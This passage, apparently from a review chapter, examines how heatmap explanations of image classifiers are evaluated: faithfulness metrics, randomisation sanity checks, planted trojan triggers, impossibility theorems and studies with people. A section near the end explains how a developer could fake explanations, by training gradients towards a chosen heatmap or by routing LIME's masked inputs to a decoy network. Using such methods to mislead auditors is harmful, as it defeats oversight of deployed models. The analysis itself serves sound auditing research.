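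*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) has the widest comparison here, grading 15 methods, including its own, on ten metrics. The table gives the ranks of four methods on ImageNet with a ResNet, calculated from the published scores.

| Metric | A heatmap does well if | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | LIME | DeepFaith |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | the score falls early when the hottest parts go first | 1 | 2 | 12 | 6 |
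| Positive perturbation | the same, up to a clear change in the prediction | 1 | 5 | 12 | 3 |
| Iterative removal of features | the same, relative to the original score | 1 | 4 | 11 | 3 |
| Region perturbation | the same, as an average fall | 2 | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| Insertion | the score rises early when the hottest parts return first | 11 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Negative perturbation | the score survives when the coldest parts go first | 15 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
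| Faithfulness correlation | the heat removed matches the fall in score | 6 | 2 | 14 | 5 |
| Faithfulness estimate | the same, compared across photographs | 5 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Infidelity | the same, for randomly chosen parts | 3 | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Monotonicity correlation | the heat removed matches the variation in score | 9 | 10 | 2 | 3 |

Integrated gradients is the best of the 15 methods on three metrics and the worst on another. LIME shows nearly the reverse pattern, although Guo and colleagues fitted its weights using only ten masked copies of each photograph, which is very few.

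They summarise the results by averaging the ranks, which gives 5.4 for integrated gradients and 8.5 for LIME. But the first four metrics in the table are closely related versions of the deletion test, so the average in effect counts that test four times and the insertion test once. If those four counted as a single metric, the averages would be about 7.2 and 7.1, and LIME would be very slightly ahead. An average over many metrics depends on how many versions of each test somebody chose to include, even though it looks more objective than a single score.

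Guo and colleagues hope to get beyond the disagreement by proving that a heatmap would be the best on all ten metrics if its heat always tracked the effect of removing parts of the image. The proof assumes that such a heatmap exists, but for many networks none can. Suppose a photograph shows two beds and two pillows, and the network needs at least one of each. Removing both beds changes the label, and so does removing both pillows, but removing one bed and one pillow doesn't. The two matching pairs should therefore have more heat than the two mixed pairs. This is impossible because both sets of pairs contain the same four objects, so their total heat must be equal.

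Shanklin and colleagues argue, more modestly, that "faithfulness" is an incomplete requirement, and that whoever chooses a metric has to justify the choice by what the explanation is for. This seems right for the choice between insertion and deletion. A hospital may want to know whether printed characters alone are sufficient to trigger a positive X-ray result, or whether they are necessary, meaning that erasing them would change the result. Knowing the explanation's purpose is less help in choosing the masking value. No hospital has a reason to care whether the test used black or grey, but that choice can decide which heatmap scores best.

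### Heatmaps chosen by the score that grades them

Once a metric becomes standard, people can build explanations to do well on it. BEE, the method by Barkan and colleagues, is the clearest case. It makes many heatmaps of one photograph by running a version of integrated gradients from different baselines and on different layers. It then keeps

m = the heatmap *m* in the set with the highest s(*m*)

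where *s* is the metric. BEE also learns in advance which kinds of baseline tend to score well, and it does all this separately for each metric. The same prediction by the same network can therefore have one heatmap for the insertion test and another for the deletion test. Barkan and colleagues report that BEE outperformed 13 other methods on eight metrics.

Picking the best-scoring of several heatmaps improves the score even if the choice is meaningless. Suppose ten heatmaps are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of the ten will score about 0.08 above the average. A competing method that produces a single heatmap doesn't get this advantage.

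DeepFaith has the same problem in a less obvious form. It trains a separate network to draw heatmaps, using examples from 14 existing methods. Before training, Guo and colleagues score every example on ten metrics and discard those that do badly on any of them. Training also rewards heatmaps whose values match the change in the classifier's score when parts of the image are removed, which is roughly what four of the metrics measure. Guo and colleagues then evaluate DeepFaith on the same ten metrics, where it has the best average rank. They use separate photographs for this, which rules out memorisation but doesn't correct any fault in the metrics. The trained network doesn't run the classifier when it draws a heatmap, so it would draw the same one even if someone had since changed the classifier.

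Even RISE has a slight advantage of this kind. Its values are average scores on partly masked photographs, and the insertion test also measures scores on such photographs, so RISE's first place in the Antwerp comparison is not very surprising.

Optimising a metric is reasonable if it measures exactly what somebody wants to know. A heatmap with the largest possible insertion area does a good job of identifying which pixels restore the score fastest against a black background. Its high score confirms that the search worked, but is not additional evidence that the network relied on those pixels in the full photograph. That evidence has to come from a different test than the one used to produce the heatmap. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, which optimises the insertion and deletion areas directly, takes a step in this direction by grading its heatmaps with two kinds of replacement and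 measuring how the scores change. But both replacements are masking values, so a heatmap that exploits the network's response to half-empty images could do well with both.

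## Tests where the right answer is known

Insertion and deletion tests score a heatmap without comparing it to a known correct one. Researchers can instead set up cases where they know part of the answer beforehand. They can destroy what a network has learned, so that a faithful explanation has to change, or plant a cue that a faithful explanation has to highlight.

### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and compared its heatmaps of the same photograph before and after. They randomised the layers one after another, from the output downwards, until the whole network was random. They also randomised single layers and left the rest unchanged. In a separate test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network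 has learned nothing general about the classes, so its accuracy on new images is no better than guessing.

In network A, the gradient of the sum is 2 for the bed, 2 for the pillow and −3 for the sink. Replacing these weights with −1, 0.5 and 4 changes the gradient to those values. A program that only outlines the objects in a photograph would draw the same picture for both sets of weights. Adebayo and colleagues found that some popular heatmaps closely resemble the output of such an edge detector, so a neat outline of a bird is poor evidence that a heatmap reflects the network.

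The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation calculates the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures. Its heatmaps hardly changed no matter how many layers the researchers scrambled. For a network trained on shuffled labels, the heatmaps still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence.

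The result for integrated gradients depended on how the researchers compared the heatmaps. In the heatmap for a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline stayed visible after they scrambled several blocks of layers. The ranking of pixels by absolute value also stayed similar. When they kept the plus and minus signs, the correlation with the original heatmap fell to about zero almost as soon as they scrambled the top layers.

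### Disputes over the randomization tests

The small calculation below uses invented numbers to show how signs can matter so much. It applies gradient × input, a simpler relative of integrated gradients that multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient.

| | Background | Background | Digit | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Gradient, trained network | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
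| Heatmap, trained network | 0 | 0 | 27 | −18 |
| Gradient, scrambled network | −1 | 4 | −2 | 3 |
| Heatmap, scrambled network | 0 | 0 | −18 | 27 |

If the signs are ignored, both heatmaps are bright on the digit and dark elsewhere, but they have opposite signs from each other at both digit pixels. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) confirms that multiplying by the input carries the picture's structure into the heatmap whatever the weights are.

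Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, had already raised this objection to an earlier paper by Adebayo's team. They traced the apparent failure of integrated gradients to ignoring signs and counting pixels that the baseline forces to zero. After they corrected both, the heatmaps for the trained and random networks were uncorrelated. The heatmaps may still look similar to people, however, and Sundararajan and Taly say more work is needed to establish how viewers interpret the difference.

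The tests also reward noise. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined SSIM, a common measure of similarity between two images, which contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two heatmaps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a constant. Suppose both variances are 1 and C is small enough to ignore. Two heatmaps with a covariance of 0.5 then get a factor of 0.5. Two heatmaps of unrelated random dots get 0, the best possible result, because the explanation counts as completely changed. Gradients in deep networks behave rather like noise, which may explain part of their success on this test.

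Binder and colleagues found that guided backpropagation did worse than the gradient methods under scrambling, but clearly better when they covered the hottest regions with blurred patches and measured how far the network's score fell. They attribute some of this conflict to scrambling, which leaves more of the network intact than one might expect. If the early layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no later layer can, so a faithful heatmap leaves the lake dark before and after scrambling. Strong responses also tend to stay influential. Suppose one filter responds ten times as strongly as another, and both get new random weights centred on zero. When the stronger filter's contribution is positive, the weaker one's exceeds it only about 3% of the time.

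*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) adds that a partly scrambled model may still make meaningful predictions, so an explanation that doesn't change isn't necessarily wrong. Binder and colleagues accept that scrambling should change an explanation somewhat, but they recommend using the test only to check for that change, not to rank the methods that pass.

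Even a failure may come from the choice of images. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so a random network and a trained one could both respond mainly to the digit, and two correct heatmaps would look alike. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore designed tasks where the relevant object was only part of the picture. They placed photographs from two groups of classes side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to classify each pair by the object from the first group. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for this network, but both halves for a random one. It also highlighted the right object when they added shapes to images of digits and trained one network to name the shape and another the digit.

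Yona and Greenfeld present only example heatmaps, which don't establish how often guided backpropagation gets the answer right. The examples do refute the claim that the method never responds to what a network has learned. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomization test, done carefully, may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

It is also fairly easy to make a method pass the sanity checks. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) compares the gradients for all labels instead of only the predicted one and sets some pixels to zero. With this change, gradient × input and layer-wise relevance propagation both pass. The change may improve the heatmaps, but passing the checks isn't enough to show that it does.

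Hedström et al. (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, propose two repairs, which *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) develops further. Smooth MPRT averages the explanations of several slightly altered copies of each image before comparing them, to reduce noise. Efficient MPRT drops the comparison of two heatmaps and measures whether complexity rises when the whole network becomes random. Its measure of complexity is entropy,

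−Σ p log₂ p

where *p* is the share of pixels at each level of heat. A heatmap with 90% of its pixels at one level and 10% at another has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and one spread evenly over four levels has 2 bits. Random dots have high entropy both before and after scrambling, so they no longer get a good score. Hedström et al. report more reliable results from both versions. A rise in entropy still doesn't establish that the simpler heatmap marked the right pixels. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, still lists the randomization test among its measures of whether an explanation reflects the model.

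### Birds with removable parts

Scrambling can expose a method that ignores the network, but it can't show whether a method that responds to it is correct. To test that, researchers need a case where they know what the network uses. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) describes the "white box check", in which researchers explain a readable model as if they couldn't read it, then compare the explanation with the model's real reasoning. Network A could serve as the readable model. In a photograph of a bed and a pillow, each object adds 2 to the network's sum, so a method that gives the pillow all the credit is wrong.

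Researchers can't read the workings of an ordinary CNN, but they can control the images. For *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) rendered 50,500 pictures of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. To measure how much the beak affects a network's prediction, a program renders the same bird without its beak and records how far the class score falls. The networks had also trained on birds with missing parts, so removing the beak, unlike covering part of a photograph with a grey patch, didn't produce an unfamiliar kind of image.

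Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. Their completeness score rises when the parts that an explanation marks are enough for the label and removing them changes it, and falls when the explanation marks irrelevant parts. For contrastivity, they ask for explanations of two other species that each share two parts with the bird in the picture, and check whether the heat moves to the shared parts. Correctness compares the explanation's ranking of the five parts with the real effects of removing them:

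correctness = 1/2 + ρ/2

Here ρ is the average rank correlation, so a score of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0.5 means no relationship. If the real order is beak, wings, feet, eyes, tail and the explanation swaps the wings and feet, ρ is 0.9 and the score is 0.95. The table gives some of the results.

| Network | Method | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Integrated gradients | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
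| VGG16 | Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| VGG16 | RISE | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| VGG16 | LIME | 0.91 | not defined | not defined |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| ResNet-50 | RISE | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| ResNet-50 | LIME | 0.86 | not defined | not defined |
| BagNet | its own patch scores | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| ProtoPNet | its own prototypes | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

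The methods were much better at finding the relevant parts than at ranking them. On ResNet-50, integrated gradients had a correctness score of 0.59, which corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.18. RISE on a vision transformer had the highest correctness in the study, 0.79, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.58. The order of the methods also changed with the network. Grad-CAM had the highest average of the three scores on VGG16 but fell well behind integrated gradients on ResNet-50, although both networks classified the birds almost perfectly.

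ProtoPNet is a network that explains a label by pointing to similar patches in its training images. Its correctness was below 0.5, so its rankings tended to run opposite to the real effects. Hesse and colleagues examined 1,000 patches, and only 510 touched the same bird part as the training patch ProtoPNet matched them to. LIME's published average of about 0.3 is misleading because Hesse and colleagues reduced its output to "important" and "not important", then counted the two scores they couldn't calculate as zeros.

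Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their known answer still depends on assuming a simplified model that processes each part separately. If either the beak or the tail is enough for a network, removing one at a time changes nothing, so the correctness test treats both as unimportant. The researchers recommend testing on natural photographs too, since their birds lack many of the difficulties of real images.

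Khakzar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, get a known answer by using the network itself to generate image features that make its output behave in a chosen way. They then check whether explanations match that behaviour. For example, if a generated patch never changes the class score, a correct heatmap should assign it no importance. The method works on an existing network without special training data, but the generated features can look quite unlike anything in a photograph.

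### Planted triggers

Researchers can test explanations on images closer to ordinary photographs by planting a trojan, a hidden rule trained into the network, such as "answer bullfrog if there is a smiley face". They add the trigger (the smiley face) to some of the training images and change those images' labels to the target class (bullfrog).

*What Do You See?* (2020) tested seven explanation methods on 36 ImageNet classifiers with planted patches, partly by measuring how much each heatmap overlapped the patch. Overlap is a fair measure only if the network learned the whole patch. If a patch is 40 by 40 pixels and the network responds only to one 20-by-20 corner, a perfect heatmap covers 400 of the 1,600 pixels and has an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.25.

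In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper and colleagues (2023) set a harder task, in which the trigger doesn't appear in the images available to the tools. They planted 12 triggers of three kinds: patches, artistic styles applied to the whole image, and objects that occur naturally in photographs. They compared nine tools, separately and together, by whether people could identify the triggers from the tools' output. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), which reused the benchmark, reports how often the patches produced the target label.

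| Trigger | Works on | Target label | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley face | any image | bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Clownfish | any image | albatross | 93.3% |
| Green star | wallets | orangutan | 98.0% |
| Strawberry | red wolves | goose | 92.0% |

The researchers also added the green star to other images without changing their labels, so that it would act as a trigger only on wallets. A tool therefore had to find the combination of star and wallet, since the star alone has no effect on most photographs. The competition added four secret triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant). One entry set a new record on the original 12 triggers by modifying a method for generating adversarial patches.

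Another entry, FEUD, estimates what a trigger looks like, describes it in words, and uses an image generator to make the estimate more recognisable. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), FEUD's developers built it mainly for patches, and it performed poorly on the other kinds of trigger, especially styles. If a tool works on one kind of planted cue but works poorly on others, there is little reason to expect it to work on natural cues.

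Natural cues are also usually weaker than planted ones. Suppose someone adds 10 × sticker to network A's sum. The sticker then raises the sum for a kitchen with a sink from −6 to 4, which changes the label to "bedroom". If the network instead naturally adds 0.5 × lamplight, lamplight raises the same kitchen's sum only to −5.5, and the label stays the same. Lamplight matters in borderline cases, such as the shadowy bedroom, whose sum would rise from −0.2 to 0.3. A tool that always finds the sticker could therefore still miss the lamplight.

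A tool's failure to find a planted trigger is more informative than its success. A tool that misses a trigger that works 95% of the time probably won't find one that only occasionally changes the label. The competition's organisers accept that real faults may not resemble trojans and describe their benchmark as a basic sanity check.

### What an attribution can't reveal

Some failures would occur even with a perfectly calculated explanation. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for methods that have two properties. An attribution method gives each feature *j* of an input *x* a number Φⱼ(f, x), relative to a baseline μ, which can be one image or a collection of them. The method is complete if

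Σⱼ Φⱼ(f, x) = f(x) − E[f(X)], with X drawn from μ

so that the numbers add up to the difference between the output for *x* and the average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, f(x) = Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ), each feature gets the number it would have got from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, the method that KernelSHAP approximates, have both properties.

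With a single feature, completeness fully determines the attribution, which must equal the model's output for the input being explained minus its output at the baseline. Let *v* be the strength of lamplight in a photograph, with a baseline of 0 and a value of 1 in the photograph being explained. Here are four possible models.

| Model f(v) | Behaviour near v = 1 | f(0) | f(1) | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
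| v | rises | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| smaller of 4v and 3 − 2v | falls | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| smaller of 2v and 1 | flat | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| larger of v and 3 − 5v | rises | 3 | 1 | −2 |

The first three models have the same attribution, but slightly more lamplight raises the output of one, lowers the output of another and does not affect the third. The first and last models are identical for every value of *v* above 0.5, but their attributions have opposite signs.

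Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls near 1, and decides from the attribution alone. On seeing an attribution of 1, the user answers "falls" with some probability *h*. That answer is right with probability 1 − *h* for the first model and *h* for the second, so the two chances always add up to 1, as they would for a coin. The general theorem has the same form:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

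Specificity is the lowest chance of correctly keeping a hypothesis, such as "the output rises", across all models for which it is true. Sensitivity is the lowest chance of correctly rejecting it across all models with the alternative behaviour. The proof relies on a sufficiently rich class containing a model for every combination of behaviour near *x* and attribution value. Two straight pieces outside the neighbourhood are enough to produce any such combination, and ordinary CNNs can represent these functions. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because one of the possible models depends on only a single feature.

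The result doesn't apply to every question. The plain gradient correctly identifies the effect of a small enough change, and the problem disappears if the model is known to be linear. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that aren't both complete and linear, though such methods may still fail. The most direct way around the theorem is to change the feature and run the model again. In the lamplight example, evaluating each model at 1.1 gives 1.1, 0.8, 1 and 1.1, which settles the question. This approach can require many evaluations when many features can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that checking ten pixels for a small combined effect would take roughly 20,000 evaluations, even for a model whose output changes only gradually.

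A worst case over all models may not describe the networks that training produces, so they also trained CNNs on three small image collections. They used each method to predict whether brightening a pixel would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that pixel at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP did little better than guessing, as did three simpler methods (the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME). On tabular data, the simpler methods sometimes did much better. The image results are a good reason not to read heatmaps pixel by pixel. But most people use a heatmap to find a region, and these experiments didn't test whether heatmaps highlight the right regions.

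*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns rankings of correlated features. If beds and pillows always appear together, one training run may produce a network that relies on beds, and another may produce an equally accurate network that relies on pillows. A single ranking for both networks must be wrong about one of them unless it ties the two features. The proof is four lines long, and a computer has checked it. The result undermines general statements about which feature a regularly retrained model needs, but an explanation of one particular network can still be correct.

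### Explanations that someone has manipulated

The lamplight table also shows how a developer could deceive people about a model. Suppose every real photograph has a lamplight value above 0.5. The first and last models then give identical outputs on all real photographs, so a developer who wants a negative attribution for lamplight can use the last model, and nobody comparing predictions on photographs would notice.

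Explanations based on gradients are open to a different trick, because a function can change its slope sharply while hardly changing its value. Adding 0.01 × sin(1000v) to the model f(v) = v moves its output by at most 0.01, but its slope, which was 1 everywhere, now swings between −9 and 11. In a real network, a developer can look for such changes by continuing to train the weights on

(change in predictions) + λ × (distance from the desired heatmap)

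where λ sets how much the heatmap matters. The predictions stay almost the same and the heatmap moves towards whatever the developer wants to show.

A developer can fool LIME by training a detector to recognize its masked copies and using that detector to switch between two networks. The unit that responded to feathers but whose visualization showed a doughnut used a similar classifier. Here, masked copies go to network A, which uses beds and pillows, and intact photographs go to network B, which uses lamplight. Ten superpixels can be masked in 1,024 ways, only one of which leaves the photograph intact. LIME therefore fits its weights almost entirely to network A and highlights the bed, even though network B classifies every intact photograph.

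The usual tests wouldn't detect this. Deletion, like LIME, runs the network on partly masked images, so covering the bed would lower the score and make the false heatmap look correct. LIME could also do well on FunnyBirds and on every planted trigger, because those tests use networks that weren't altered to deceive it.

An auditor approving a network therefore shouldn't treat a reassuring explanation as evidence on its own, especially if the developer chose the method or supplied the heatmaps. A damaging explanation deserves more weight, since a developer has little reason to fake one. Realistic changes to the input give better evidence. For example, the auditor could compare the network's outputs on photographs of the same bedrooms by daylight and by lamplight, because the switch would send both to network B. The developer's detector must not be able to tell these photographs from ordinary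 inputs, so the auditor should choose them privately. The auditor also needs assurance that the network under test is the one in use. Access to its weights would make a crude switch much easier to find.

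## Tests with people

Auditors and clerks use explanations to do a job, so researchers can test an explanation by giving participants a similar job and counting how often they succeed. Participants may have to choose the better of two networks, predict a network's output for a new image, or tell its right predictions from its wrong ones. They may also have to notice a spurious cue, such as a hospital tag that correlates with one label in the training images but has no medical connection to it.

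These tasks measure usefulness. Researchers still ask people for their opinion of an explanation, as in the ratings of generated sentences, but this measures plausibility. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether heatmaps gave enough information and whether they trusted the classification.

### Choosing the better network

In 2017, Selvaraju and colleagues ran two early studies with Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM's coarse heatmap by the finer one from guided backpropagation. In the first study, 43 online workers saw a heatmap for one of the two kinds of object in a photograph and had to name that object. They were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with guided backpropagation alone, compared with about 50% for guessing. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 participants did a similar task. A good score shows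 that the heatmap changes with the class it is meant to explain, which is a minimal requirement. However, a program that outlined the object to be named without running the network would also score very well.

In the second study, 54 workers compared VGG-16 with the less accurate AlexNet. They saw only photographs that both networks had labelled correctly, so any preference had to come from the heatmaps. On a scale from −2 to 2, where 2 meant that VGG-16 was clearly more reliable, their ratings averaged 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

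The workers preferred the more accurate network, but perhaps because its heatmaps looked neater, not because they understood its reasoning. Guided backpropagation did nearly as well, although its heatmaps hardly change when someone scrambles the network's weights. The test used only one pair of networks, so the more accurate one could easily have produced the neater heatmaps too.

### Predicting the network's output

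Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's outputs with the help of its explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two versions. In forward simulation, the person sees an input and its explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, its output and the explanation, then predicts the output for an altered input.

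An explanation can pass a forward simulation test by giving the answer away. If a program put a red dot in the corner of every heatmap for "bedroom", people could predict the label perfectly without learning anything about the network.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, closed this loophole by hiding the explanations during the test. Each participant studied five images with the network's labels and heatmaps, then predicted its labels for seven new images without heatmaps. There were three such rounds. The researchers collected data from 1,150 people online and kept about 240 for each of three tasks, or roughly 30 per group. Each person saw only one kind of heatmap, and one group saw none. The score is

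utility = accuracy of people who studied heatmaps / accuracy of people who studied none

In the first task, InceptionV1 separated huskies from wolves by the background. It had misclassified half the examples, so participants who relied on recognising the animals would predict its labels badly. The second task used two families of leaves that people can't easily tell apart by shape. The third used ResNet50's labels for kit foxes and red foxes, half of which were also wrong.

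The table gives the utility of each method. An asterisk marks a reliable improvement over no heatmap. Occlusion covers patches of the image and records how the score changes. The control heatmap marks eye-catching parts of the image without using the network.

| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
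| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

On the huskies and wolves, people who had studied Grad-CAM averaged 82.5% over the three rounds and people who had studied no heatmaps averaged 61.6%, a ratio of 1.34. On the foxes, no method helped, and Grad-CAM had the lowest score, although the differences were not statistically significant.

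Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show people where to look without showing which property matters there. If the heatmap marks the ears of both kinds of fox, for example, the participant still doesn't know what about the ears to check. In their measurements, heatmaps helped less when the marked regions looked alike in the two classes. Their explanation seems good for the foxes, but the three tasks differed in many other ways. The researchers also suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none, because the control heatmap lowered accuracy, but the drop was slight and occurred on two of the three tasks.

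Colin and colleagues then compared utility with each method's result on the deletion test. The relationship was weak and possibly negative, since the least useful methods on the first two tasks were among the best on deletion. They conclude that faithfulness metrics are poor predictors of usefulness. But the deletion test favours scattered heatmaps over coarse ones like Grad-CAM's, so the weak relationship may be due more to this bias than to a lack of connection between faithfulness and usefulness.

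A high utility score shows that people learned something true about the network's behaviour on images like those in the test. In effect, the score measures fidelity with a person as the stand-in model, so it doesn't establish which features the network used. A low score doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful, because people may find it too complex to use.

Studies with people are also slow, so *ConSim* (2025) allows a language model to take the participant's place. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that the language model can ignore the explanation, in which case the score measures how well the language model guesses labels.

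### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people tell which predictions are wrong, with 950 people in 19 studies of 50 each. It compared Grad-CAM with three networks designed to be readable: BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which follows a series of yes-or-no comparisons with patches from its training images.

In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible labels, with the label names hidden, and chose the correct label. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time in this second task. The table shows the results for photographs of birds.

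| Explanation | Believed the label, network right | Believed the label, network wrong | Chose correctly from four, network right | Chose correctly from four, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | – |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | – |

With Grad-CAM, people believed wrong labels almost as often as right ones. When they had to pick the correct label from four, each with its own explanation, they did well if the network was right but hardly better than guessing if it was wrong. They apparently chose the explanation that looked best, which usually belonged to the label the network had predicted. On ImageNet photographs, people believed 55% of the wrong labels with Grad-CAM and 64% with BagNet.

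These failures don't show that the explanations were unfaithful. Suppose network A receives a photograph of a kitchen with a sofa bed and a pillow, and the sink is out of the frame. Its sum is 1 and the label is "bedroom". The true reason for the label is that the photograph shows a bed and a pillow and no sink, and this reason will probably convince people that the wrong label is right.

Some of the results also depend on how the researchers presented each method. They simplified ProtoPNet and ProtoTree because the full explanations overwhelmed people in pilot studies. Colin and colleagues object that the simplification makes the comparison unfair, since complexity is one of an explanation's real drawbacks. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) adds that the study hid the strength of each match, which those networks use to choose a label.

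### Noticing a spurious cue

Selvaraju and colleagues give an encouraging example of finding a spurious cue. They trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles. After they added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy on a more balanced test rose from 82% to 90%. But they were experts examining their own network, and they could check their suspicion of bias by counting the men and women in the training pictures.

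Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained some networks to rely on a planted cue, such as a text tag, stripes or a blurred background, and tested whether people would notice. The 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, judged networks that classify dog breeds. Some participants, chosen at random, received a warning about possible spurious cues. Everyone rated how likely they were to recommend the network for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

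One group of participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, and a second saw the training images that most influenced the prediction. A third group saw results from TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has defined. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, warning |
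|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the faulty network. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective without prior knowledge of the cue, but their table is slightly more favourable to the methods. People without a warning rated the faulty network one point below the sound one if they had SmoothGrad or TCAV, and rated the two the same if they had no explanation. The explanations seem to have raised some doubt, though a median rating of 3 wouldn't stop a hospital from using a faulty network.

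Heatmaps can also mark a cue that the network doesn't rely on, as they often did with the tag in separate measurements without participants. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some methods may be able to detect unknown cues, but its evidence is a score computed automatically. Such a score can show that the explanations of sound and faulty networks differ, but not that a person would notice the difference.

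The husky result is easier to reconcile with this study because snow is easy to name and much easier to notice than a subtle blur. Colin's participants also had examples of the network's mistakes beside the heatmaps.

### Trust and better decisions

People may trust a prediction more when it comes with an explanation, whether or not the prediction is right. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust. This correlation accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust and doesn't distinguish between trust in right and wrong predictions.

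Kim and colleagues did separate them, and most participants believed wrong predictions that came with explanations. But every participant saw an explanation, so the study can't establish that the explanations caused the belief. In the dog-breed study, explanations made people who hadn't been warned more cautious about the faulty network. Explanations don't prevent misplaced trust, but the evidence that they increase it is mixed, at least for images. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* (Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas, 2026) also describes mixed results from attempts to reduce overreliance on AI, some of which seem to have made it worse.

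People like having explanations. HIVE's participants would choose a network without explanations only if it was at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk use, and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk one.

The wider evidence on decisions is only slightly more encouraging. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles on many kinds of classification task. People with AI advice and explanations did better than people with no help, but only a little better than people with AI advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so even this small benefit may be an overestimate. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

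Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 studies and offered a possible reason for the disappointing results. They measured whether a person and an AI together outperformed the better of the two alone. If a person scores 70%, the AI 90% and the pair 85%, the result counts as negative, although the person did better with the AI than alone.

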